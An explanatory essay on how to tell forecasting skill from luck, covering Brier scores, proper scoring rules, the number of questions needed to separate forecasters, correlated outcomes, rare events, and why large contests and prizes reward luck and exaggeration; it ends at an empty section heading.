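# Which task properties let forecasting skill be distinguished from luck

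## What does it mean for a forecaster to be skilled rather than lucky?

Forecasting skill is the ability to consistently predict events more accurately than a simple baseline, such as the historical frequency. Luck is the part of a forecaster's results that comes from how uncertain events happened to turn out. Every track record reflects both, so anyone who hires a forecaster, invests with one or takes policy advice from one has to estimate how much of the record is due to skill. This is easy for some tasks and nearly impossible for others, even when the forecaster is very good.

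Two hypothetical forecasters have each been right 80% of the time over ten years. One says each morning whether it will rain that day, in a town where it rains on half of all days. The other says each January whether gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) will grow faster or slower than in a typical year. The rain forecaster has made about 2,900 correct calls out of 3,650, which guessing would essentially never produce. Wet days come in runs, so the days are not fully separate tests, but even if only one day in ten counted, guessing would still essentially never produce an 80% record.

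The economist got eight calls out of ten right. Someone tossing a coin does at least that well about one time in eighteen, so about two or three in fifty coin-tossers would be expected to match that record. Growth also comes in spells, so an economist who says "faster" every January will look skilled through a long boom. The economist may still be the better forecaster of the two, but ten calls are too few to tell.

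### Scoring a probability

Most serious forecasting uses probabilities, because scoring forecasts only as right or wrong gives the same credit to a forecaster who is nearly sure and one who is barely leaning. Forecasts can be scored only after the question resolves, meaning that its outcome becomes known.

The usual score goes back to Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. A forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 70% for rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

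Brier scored ten real forecasts from a period when it rained three times. His version of the score added the squared gap for "no rain" to the one for "rain", which doubles every figure. The forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could do no better than to say 30% every time, which would score 0.21 on the same scale, so the real forecasts improved the score from 0.21 to 0.095. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, but it doesn't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella.

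The reason for squaring the gap is honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and wonders what number to announce. The average penalty to expect, given that belief, depends on the scoring rule:

| Announced probability | Expected squared gap (Brier) | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

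A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening does best, on average, by saying 70% under the Brier score, but by claiming certainty when scored on the plain gap between forecast and outcome. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the honest forecast is the only best one, as it is under the Brier score. If the scoring rule isn't proper, a ranking of forecasters partly measures how well they game the score.

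A proper score still doesn't make records from different places comparable. A forecaster who knows only the local frequency of rain, and states it every day, scores 0.25 in a town where half the days are wet and 0.09 in a town where one day in ten is. In the dry town, that forecaster will beat a fairly good one in the wet town who scores 0.15. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons mix up how predictable the weather is with how well anyone predicted it, and that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations. Meteorologists partly correct for this with skill scores, which measure how much of the gap between a baseline forecast and a perfect one the forecaster closed. Brier's ten forecasts closed about 55% of it.

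### What a single outcome can show

One day's weather can't show whether a 70% forecast of rain was right. Rain is also more likely than not under a forecast of 60% or 90%, and a dry day should follow three in ten forecasts of 70%. If one forecaster said 70% and another said 60%, a wet day favours the first by odds of only 7 to 6.

The algebra of the Brier score makes the problem visible. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, splits the score on one question into three parts. With q for the forecast, p for the true probability and X for the outcome, and with the signs arranged so that lower is better, the split is:

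(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p)

The first term is the score that a forecaster who knew the true probability would get on average. The second is the penalty for being wrong about that probability, and it is the term that depends on skill. The third is luck, which averages out to zero over many questions. If the true chance of rain is 70% and the forecaster says 70%, the first term is 0.21, the penalty is zero, and luck improves the score by 0.12 on a wet day or worsens it by 0.28 on a dry one. A forecaster who is off by ten percentage points pays a penalty of 0.01. On any one question, then, luck is more than ten times as large as the effect of a fairly serious error. Nobody can check a forecast against p directly, because, as MacKay notes, the true probability is never known.

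One outcome can still count heavily against an extreme forecast. On the day of the 2016 US presidential election, a forecaster who later wrote about it for the Center for Politics gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning. Nate Silver's model gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance, which Silver defended as a success for modelling in remarks quoted by Big Think. Trump's win favours Silver's 30% over the other forecaster's implied 2% by odds of 15 to 1, but it barely helps decide between 30% and 35%.

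### Three questions that people run together

Arguments over whether a field has any skilled forecasters often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. One question is how far the best possible forecast could beat the baseline, which is the predictability of the quantity being forecast. Another is how much forecasters differ in their true long-run accuracy, which is the spread of ability. A third is whether the available record is good enough to show the differences that exist.

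Predictability is hard to measure because nobody has the best possible forecast. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Their best model, which used unusually rich data, explained less than half of the variance. The unexplained variance could mean that the model is poor or that the process is partly random. The score alone can't show which, so the best existing forecast gives only a lower bound on predictability.

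Weather is the standard example of a predictable quantity whose forecasters barely differ. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that human forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, agreed closely with one another, and did about as well as a simple linear regression. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. All of these forecasters were skilled in the sense that they would beat the historical average, but an excellent record would not show that one of them was better than the others.

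Presidential elections are too infrequent to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones quickly. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) simulated forecasters of differing ability and counted how many elections it would take for the difference to show. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a pundit who flips coins. Separating an 89%-accurate forecaster from an 85%-accurate rival takes 2,588 years. The fifty state results in each election provide less evidence than fifty independent results would, because polling errors in one state tend to recur in others.

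The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks it is an overstatement to say that telling a good election forecast from a coin flip takes a century. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he argues that counting only wins and losses throws away the margin of victory. Models based on the economy and incumbency correctly had the Republicans as heavy favourites in 1984 and 1988, and a coin flip can't identify a heavy favourite. This argument seems right. But Gelman concedes that once absurd forecasts are excluded, such as those giving Clinton a 99% chance of winning, accuracy gives essentially no way of choosing among the reasonable ones, since elections are few and the models change between them.

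Forecasters can differ in ability even when the outcome is unpredictable. Nobody can predict a fair coin, but a forecaster who always gives the baseline forecast of 50% will get a Brier score of 0.25, while one who always says 90% for heads will average 0.41, which is worse because lower scores are better. In very noisy fields, much of the spread in ability may come from how far some forecasters fall short of the baseline.

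### Persistence, and how it misleads

The usual test for skill is persistence, the tendency of those who did well in one period to do well in the next. If luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next, whatever carries over should be something other than luck.

How much persistence to expect depends on the reliability of the scores, the share of their variation that reflects stable differences between forecasters. (Meteorologists also use the word for calibration, which is a different thing.) In symbols:

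reliability = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

Martin and colleagues describe the two ends of this scale, for success in general, as a "skill world", where differences in skill account for nearly all the variation in results, and a "luck world", where they account for almost none. Most real activities lie somewhere in between, and there extreme performers tend to score closer to average the next time because part of their result was luck. This is called regression to the mean. If the average Brier score in a group is 0.20, one member scores 0.14, and the reliability is 0.4, the best guess for that member's score on similar questions next year is 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.176. With a reliability of zero, the best guess would be the group average of 0.20.

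If top scorers as a group maintain their performance, that suggests they are skilled. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) makes this argument about the best performers in a series of geopolitical tournaments, whose scores did not regress toward the mean as expected for two years in a row.

Persistent success does not prove skill, though, because a forecaster's habits and circumstances can persist too. The economist who always predicts "faster" has a bias that will look like insight while the boom lasts. Mutual funds are the best-documented case. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) found that funds with good returns tended to repeat them, but that common factors in stock returns and differences in expenses explained almost all of this persistence. Much of the apparent "hot hand" came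 from momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently risen to keep rising, which lifts any fund that holds them. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* (Choi and Zhao, 2021) reproduced the result for 1963–1993 but found no significant persistence in 1994–2018, partly because the favoured investing styles had become less profitable.

A forecaster can also build a lasting record by copying others. According to the practitioner's guide in Entropic Thoughts' *Brier Score*, someone who repeats the average of everyone else's forecasts can get great scores that reveal nothing about their own judgment. MacKay describes a football prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York. MacKay won it in 2010 by a margin of 0.002, and thinks this was probably luck. The runner-up, the head of department, had taken every probability from bookmakers' odds. Copied odds are fine for someone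 who only wants accurate forecasts, but they don't show how well the head of department would forecast a question without a betting market.

The test can also miss real skill when a skilled forecaster's success doesn't visibly persist. Noise alone can hide skill in a short record, and so can improvement among rivals. MacKay did much worse in later tournaments, after colleagues began using official team data in their estimates, and it is hard to tell from the rankings alone how much of the decline came from less luck and how much from stronger competition.

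In finance, a manager's skill can fail to show up in a fund's returns, as Berk and Green (2004) explain in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. Suppose a manager can find $5 million a year in mispriced stocks. On a fund of $100 million, that is an extra 5%. If investors respond by adding money until the fund reaches $1 billion, the same $5 million is an extra 0.5%, which fees can easily cancel out. The manager is as skilled as before but no longer outperforms. In their model, past returns therefore don't predict future returns, even though managers differ in ability. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles changes in fund size that come from investment returns, and proposes a different one. The choice of measure still matters in practice. In *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*,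 Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) measured skill as the dollars a fund extracts from the market and found large differences between funds, which lasted for as long as ten years.

Whether a record can separate skill from luck depends on the task as well as the forecaster. Skill is easier to detect when there are many resolved forecasts and when the noise in each outcome is small relative to the differences in ability between forecasters. Independent outcomes provide more information than correlated ones. Fast feedback lets a record build up and helps forecasters learn, while a stable environment keeps old results relevant to new questions. Competition can remove a forecaster's visible advantage without reducing their skill.

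## How many forecasts does it take to tell two forecasters apart?

It takes several hundred questions to tell a perfect forecaster from one whose probabilities are always ten percentage points off, and a few thousand if the error is five points. Both figures follow algebraically from the Brier score and assume good conditions, in which the forecasters answer the same questions and the outcomes are independent.

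### The cost of an error and the size of the luck

On average, the luck term in MacKay's split of the Brier score disappears. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls p(1 − p) the "irreducible randomness", which is the same for everyone who answers the question. The forecaster's own error adds (q − p)², and because it is squared, a small error adds very little. Cutting an error from ten points to five reduces this term from 0.01 to 0.0025.

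Now compare a perfect forecaster, who states p, with a rival who states p + d. If X is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the rival's score minus the perfect forecaster's score is:

(X − p − d)² − (X − p)² = d² − 2d(X − p)

Since X − p averages zero, the rival does worse by d² per question on average. The standard deviation of X is √(p(1 − p)), so the standard deviation of the difference is 2d√(p(1 − p)). Halving d divides the average difference by four but only halves the standard deviation, so small differences in skill are hard to distinguish from luck.

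On each toss of a fair coin, the perfect forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25. The rival says 60% for heads and scores 0.16 on heads or 0.36 on tails, which is 0.09 better or 0.11 worse. The rival therefore does worse by 0.01 per toss on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over many tosses the expected gap per toss stays at 0.01, but the standard deviation of the average gap shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses that standard deviation is also 0.01, so the rival is ahead whenever luck helps by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. After 400 tosses the rival is ahead about 2% of the time. MacKay gets the same two percentages for a ten-point error when the true probability is one half.

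Being ahead is weaker than being demonstrably better, because one of two equally good forecasters will nearly always be ahead too. Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and that detects a real difference 80% of the time. For the coin example, the two standards compare as follows:

| Shared questions | Chance that the worse forecaster is ahead | Chance that the test detects the difference |
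|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 7% |
| 100 | 16% | 17% |
| 400 | 2% | 52% |
| 780 | 0.3% | 80% |

To detect the difference 80% of the time, the average difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of that average: 1.96 to pass the 5% test, and another 0.84 to pass it four times out of five. Solving for the number of questions gives:

n ≈ 2.8² × 4p(1 − p) / d²

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for people who test language models, derives a more general version of this formula. Here are the numbers for several errors and true probabilities:

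| Size of the error (d) | p = 50% | p = 20% or 80% | p = 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19,600 | 12,500 | 7,100 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 10 points | 780 | 500 | 280 |
| 20 points | 200 | 130 | 70 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed. Fewer are needed as p moves away from 50%, because the outcomes are less uncertain. But a 10-point error is more serious in some columns than in others. Saying 20% for an event with a 10% chance overstates its probability by a factor of two, while saying 60% for a coin toss overstates it by only a fifth.

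We can use the same reasoning, with monthly returns in place of questions, to calculate how many years it takes to detect a fund's alpha (its return beyond what known market factors explain).

### Two imperfect forecasters

For real forecasts, the true probability p is unknown, so MacKay puts an upper limit on how much luck can affect the score difference. If two forecasters' probabilities have a root-mean-square difference of δ over n questions, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores is at most δ/√n, whatever the true probabilities are. If δ is ten percentage points and n is 100, this limit is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is good evidence of a real difference.

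MacKay also uses 0.02 as a rule of thumb for the York football tournament, which had 64 matches with three possible results each. MacKay won by a tenth of that margin. The top 15 to 20 entrants were within 0.1 of one another, and MacKay thinks their ranks are accurate only to within about three to five places either way.

The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart depends on how far apart their forecasts are, as well as on how wrong each one is. Suppose one forecaster is off by five points and the other by ten, on events with a 50% chance. If they err in the same direction, with forecasts of 55% and 60%, it takes about 350 questions to separate them. If they err in opposite directions, with forecasts of 45% and 60%, it takes about 3,100. The gap in skill is the same in both cases, but luck causes larger swings in the difference between their scores when the forecasts are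 further apart.

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, an article in the journal of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, studies this question by simulation. The author, a Metaculus employee, drew 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, generated an outcome for each, and compared a perfect forecaster with several noisy ones, repeating the process 1,000 times. He or she added the noise to the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a far bolder change than moving from 50% to 55%. The article uses the log score, another proper scoring rule, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

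In a 50-question tournament, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in accuracy, a standard test found a significant difference less than half the time. These results all assume independent questions and a perfect opponent, which real tournaments don't have.

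One reader of the article asked whether anyone should care about a difference that 100 questions can't reveal. Someone replied that being consistently off by ten points does matter. Both have a point. Someone who has to choose between two forecasters today should pick the one who is ahead, even without a significant result. The undetected error matters when the forecaster will answer thousands of questions, or when ten points would change a decision. These odds also apply only to a single pair. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, it is much more likely that someone will win by luck.

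### Why both should answer the same questions

The calculations so far compare two forecasters' scores on the same question, so p(1 − p) cancels out. It doesn't cancel if they answer different questions, and one of them may then score better only because their questions were easier.

Scores usually vary much more between questions than between forecasters. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven language models 40 questions from each of three sources. Differences between questions accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between models accounted for 0.5% to 7.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, but the questions' share is so much larger that the imprecision hardly matters here.

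Aldous's simulated tournament shows how much sharing questions reduces the number needed. It has 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and in 87% of runs a perfect forecaster beats one who is off by ten percentage points. Detecting that difference to the standard used above takes roughly 500 shared questions. If each forecaster answered a separate random selection from the same pool, each would need several thousand, because one might draw easier questions and the randomness in their outcomes would no longer partly cancel.

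Letting forecasters choose their own questions makes the problem worse, because they can improve their average scores by picking easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, consider requiring every forecaster to answer every question. Alternatively, the organisers can assume that a forecaster agrees with the community median on any question they skip. This removes the reward for avoiding hard questions, but it gives no reward to the people who forecast first and help create the median.

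When forecasters can't all answer the same questions, their scores need adjusting for difficulty. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, has done this by estimating each question's difficulty from the scores of all the forecasting methods. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjusted score as the Brier score minus the question's difficulty plus the average difficulty. Suppose a typical forecaster scores 0.30 on one question and 0.20 on questions in general. Someone who scores 0.28 on that question gets an adjusted score of 0.18, which is slightly better than average.

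Timing also affects difficulty, because most questions get easier as their deadline approaches. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) adjusts for both the question and the timing by subtracting the score of a local crowd, which is the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people on the same question. Late forecasters are therefore compared with other late forecasters.

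A more elaborate method comes from educational testing, where item response models jointly estimate each student's ability and each question's properties. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapted these models to proper scoring rules. Their model accounts for how hard a question is and how sharply scores on it separate good forecasters from bad ones (its discrimination). A question that everyone gets right, or that only luck decides, therefore counts for little.

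Adjusting scores for question difficulty works only if the forecasters' questions overlap enough to estimate difficulty fairly. Good Judgment, a company that employs highly accurate human forecasters known as superforecasters, questions whether the ForecastBench leaderboard has enough overlap. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones. Comparing the two groups is therefore partly extrapolation.

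### From one question to a whole record

Comparing two forecasters shows whether one is better than the other. Reliability is the useful measure of how much a whole set of scores reflects ability.

Averaging over n questions leaves the variance of ability unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by n. If r is the reliability of a score on a single question, the reliability of the average is:

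R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test will become if they make it longer. Two kinds of question, one with r = 0.10 and one with r = 0.01, give very different records:

| Number of questions | R if r = 0.10 | R if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

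With r = 0.01, it takes 220 questions to match the reliability of 20 questions with r = 0.10. The value of r also affects how far a top forecaster's score should be expected to regress to the mean. If someone scores 0.14 over 20 questions in a group that averages 0.20, the best guess for their next score is about 0.16 if r = 0.10, and 0.19 if r = 0.01.

A low r can mean that outcomes are noisy or that the forecasters are about equally good, even if all of them are excellent. Suppose forecasters' true long-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise on one question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Then r = 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.10. If the standard deviation of true scores falls to 0.015 and the noise stays the same, r drops to 0.01. With the original spread of ability, the noise would have to rise from 0.15 to 0.50 to lower r that far.

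The few available measurements cover about this range. Once differences between questions are set aside, the variance shares Jenkins and Cardei report imply an r of roughly 0.03 to 0.19 for their seven models. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,147 people recruited online several sets of six forecasting questions about quantities such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate. In one format, participants divided 100% among five ranges of values. The reliability of a six-question set was between 0.06 and 0.56, which implies an r between about 0.01 and 0.18.

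In the other format, participants named the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. Reliability rose to between 0.54 and 0.76, for an r of about 0.16 to 0.35. Zhu and colleagues' simulations suggest that the first format is less reliable because it gives most people similar scores when an outcome is unsurprising, and because a very surprising outcome can give a perfect score to a poor forecaster who made an extreme bet.

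So the design of a question can matter as much as the number of questions. But some participants misunderstood the second format and entered their values in reverse order, which may explain part of the improvement. Someone who is confused in the same way every time does consistently badly, and that consistency also raises reliability.

*The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (Ellis, 2023) shows that the formula applies when the questions are a random selection from a large pool and the noise is independent from question to question, even if the questions vary in difficulty or test several skills. Of these conditions, forecasting records are most likely to violate the independence of noise. Ellis's simulations also show that for short tests that mix several skills, the formula can overestimate how much extra questions will improve reliability.

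### When outcomes move together

Many questions can depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting American policy for 2025 in September 2024. The result of the presidential election affects many of the answers, so a forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well or very badly on many questions at once.

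If the luck on any two questions has a correlation of c, the effective sample size of n questions is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

A c of 0.05 would be hard to notice by looking at a few questions, but it makes 100 questions equivalent to about 17 independent ones. A thousand questions are equivalent to fewer than 20, and the limit for any number of questions is 1/c = 20. The organisers therefore can't reach the 780 independent questions needed to detect a ten-point error by adding more questions on the same theme.

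Adding new themes helps much more. If 1,000 questions fall into 100 unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, each group is worth about 3.6 independent questions and the whole set is worth about 360. Miller gives the real example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the correlation between questions on the same passage tripled the margin of error, so the test was worth only about 1,000 independent questions.

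For forecasts, c should describe the luck in the comparison between two forecasters, not the outcomes. If one forecaster is more optimistic than the other about everything, a recession will hurt that forecaster on every economic question. If their disagreements point in different directions, some of the shared luck cancels out.

Shared luck can also look like skill. An analyst might split a record into odd- and even-numbered questions and find that the same people did well on both sets. If one election influenced both sets, the people who guessed the winner would do well on both. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, changing both the forecast date and the resolution date each time. Otherwise the same election can affect every period.

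### Rare events

A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to events that really have a 1% chance overstates the risk by a factor of two. By the formula above, detecting this takes about 3,100 questions, which would mean about 3,100 years of annual forecasts for a disaster that strikes once a century. If the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 0.2%, it takes about 31,000 questions. In both cases, the event has to happen about 31 times before the error can be detected.

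An average Brier score also gives rare events very little weight. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, 50 about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only say 50% on the other questions scores 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions scores about 0.10, which is better. Someone who mostly cares about disasters might well prefer the first forecaster.

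Forecasters are even harder to tell apart on the most extreme outcomes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, build on a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about its extremes, because a forecast can get the extremes badly wrong and still have almost the same expected score. They conclude that forecasts of extremes need other tests as well. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) objects that the same argument would count against scoring rules for ordinary quantities such as a variance. On this view the real limit is the data, which seems a more useful way to see the problem because a different test wouldn't add observations of extremes. For example, if two flood models disagree only about floods with a one-in-a-thousand chance each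 year, 50 years of records have about a 5% chance of containing even one flood that could help to choose between them.

A simulation can supply true probabilities. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 AI models about the future of simulated cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity. They then ran each city forward 1,000 times from the same starting point. The share of runs in which an event happened closely estimates its true probability, so they could calculate (q − p)² directly instead of relying on luck to average out. On 940 questions about events with a chance of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None of the models did better than a constant forecast of 5%. Some overestimation was to be expected, because the researchers chose these questions for their low true probabilities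 and the models saw only a written report on each city.

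## Why is the winner of a large contest often not the best forecaster?

In a large contest, somebody is almost certain to be very lucky, and the winner is usually both good and lucky. Suppose 300 people each call 100 coin tosses. The average caller gets 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best of the 300 should get about 64. Any one person has only about one chance in 300 of doing that well, but among 300 people we should expect about one to do so by luck alone.

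The top scorer's luck grows slowly with the number of entrants. If scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer among 10 equally able entrants should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, among 100 about 2.5, and among 1,000 about 3.2.

Usually entrants differ in ability too. If luck affected everyone's score equally and the scores had a reliability of 0.5, about half of the winner's lead over the average would be luck. The winner of a 300-person contest would still be one of the 20 most able entrants about three-quarters of the time, and the most able entrant would be more likely to win than anyone else. In probability forecasting, though, luck doesn't affect everyone equally.

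### Aldous's paradox

Aldous simulated a 100-question tournament with 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. On each question, a contestant with a ten-point error stated a probability ten points too high or too low, at random. In a one-on-one comparison, a perfect forecaster beat someone with a 20-point error 99% of the time. But the winner of the tournament was most likely to rank around 100th in true accuracy, with an error of about ten points, and the most accurate contestants never won.

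The most accurate contestants give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more. Their errors worsen their scores a little on average, but in a big enough field some of them will happen to err mostly in the direction of the actual outcomes. Aldous compares contestants to people who shoot at red targets but are scored by how close their shots land to invisible blue targets, each placed at random near a red one. The good shooters all hit near the red targets and score about the same, while a few of the poor shooters happen to hit closer to the blue ones.

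The arithmetic is simplest if all 100 questions have a true probability of 50%. A contestant whose error is d then has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + d², and luck moves the score with a standard deviation of d/10:

| Typical error | Expected Brier score | Standard deviation | Score after luck of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 5 points | 0.253 | 0.005 | 0.238 |
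| 10 points | 0.260 | 0.010 | 0.230 |
| 15 points | 0.273 | 0.015 | 0.228 |
| 20 points | 0.290 | 0.020 | 0.230 |
| 30 points | 0.340 | 0.030 | 0.250 |

The luckiest of 300 contestants should be close to three standard deviations luckier than average, so the winning score should be about 0.23, and it will probably come from someone with a fairly large error. Aldous points out that sport is different because a mistake there nearly always hurts the result, whereas forecasting 60% for a coin toss improves the score half the time.

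The paradox depends on the best forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 5, 10 or 15 points, less skilled contestants soon became less likely to win. The best contestants' forecasts now scattered around the true probabilities too, so they could also get lucky. Even then, the winners and the top ten finishers were less concentrated among the very best forecasters than he had expected. He concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. Nobody knows how close forecasters are in real tournaments.

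Aldous also doubts his assumption that errors are independent between contestants and between questions. Real contestants read the same news, so most will tend to be wrong in the same direction on a given question. That should make lucky outliers rarer, because 300 similar people produce fewer different combinations of forecasts than 300 independent ones. But one person's errors can also be linked across questions, as when someone treats one candidate's victory as certain, so luck can affect scores more than it does in the simulation. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so the mechanism is more reliable than the figure of 100th place.

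### How many World Cups would it take?

*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar analysis of a real contest, in which people estimated the probability of a win, loss or draw for the tournament's 64 matches. Of the 511 people who registered, 57 forecast every match. A statistical model called Esportes em Números won with an average of 72.7 points out of 100 per match, just ahead of another model with 72.6.

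To find out how well first place indicated skill, the researchers simulated the matches 100,000 times, assuming that the winner's probabilities were exactly right. The winner came first in only 28% of the simulations. The third-placed entry had averaged the odds of several bookmakers. When the researchers instead assumed that its probabilities were exactly right, it came first in only 6% of the simulations, though it finished sixth on average. This is probably because many entries were close to the bookmakers' odds and one of them was nearly always a little luckier.

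The researchers then simulated longer contests by drawing repeatedly from the same 64 matches. The winner needed about 576 matches, or nine tournaments of that size, to have a 95% chance of coming first. The bookmakers' average needed about 1,024.

Someone who copied the forecasts of whoever was in first place before each match would have finished 40th. Averaging the forecasts of the top five would have earned 23rd place, averaging the top 20 would have earned 17th, and averaging everybody would have tied for 12th. This is only one tournament, so the exact order is noisy, but the pattern is what we should expect if early leaders owe much of their position to luck.

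### Why prizes encourage exaggeration

So far, all the contestants have stated what they believe, but a prize for first place gives them a reason not to. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts give the best average score, but winning a large contest takes an unusually good one. A contestant who only cares about winning loses nothing by finishing last instead of second.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. An event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If she instead says 0% or 100%, she wins half the time.

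Contestants sometimes submit forecasts chosen to place highly instead of their best estimates. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science website Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. Landgraf estimated each team's chances, modelled what the other contestants were likely to submit, and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. In an interview quoted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he put his chance of a top-five finish at 15% with his plain estimates and 25% with two optimised entries. Some of the gain presumably came from having a second entry.

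The blogger Scott Alexander ran a contest with 508 entrants and 71 questions about 2022. In *Who Predicted 2022?* (Alexander, 2023), the winner, Ryan Kupyn, says he thought the other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he raised his probabilities for the effects he expected an invasion to have on inflation and asset prices. He thinks he would have done much worse than average if Russia hadn't invaded. The entrant in eighth place admitted to being deliberately overconfident, accepting a slightly lower expected score for a better chance of winning.

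Exaggeration helps most in short contests. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* simulates a five-question tournament between a perfect forecaster and 30 rivals. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, only slightly more than the 10% expected by chance. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to about 17%. The gain from distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared after about ten questions.

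*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that making a contest longer does not guarantee honest forecasts, although Aldous says roughly that it does. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of happening, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. If the informed forecaster says 90%, the rivals win when more than 30% of the events fail to happen. If the informed forecaster says 70%, the rivals win only when more than 40% fail to happen. The informed forecaster is therefore more likely to win by hedging, however many events there are.

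The gain is tiny, though, because with 32 events an honest leader would lose less than one contest in a thousand. Hedging does more harm to anyone who wanted to use the forecasts, because they see 70% instead of 90%. Monroe and colleagues expect hedging to be rare, since few contests have such a clear leader. When several good forecasters are close together, each has to beat the best score among the others, which again gives them a reason to exaggerate.

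### Contests that reward honesty

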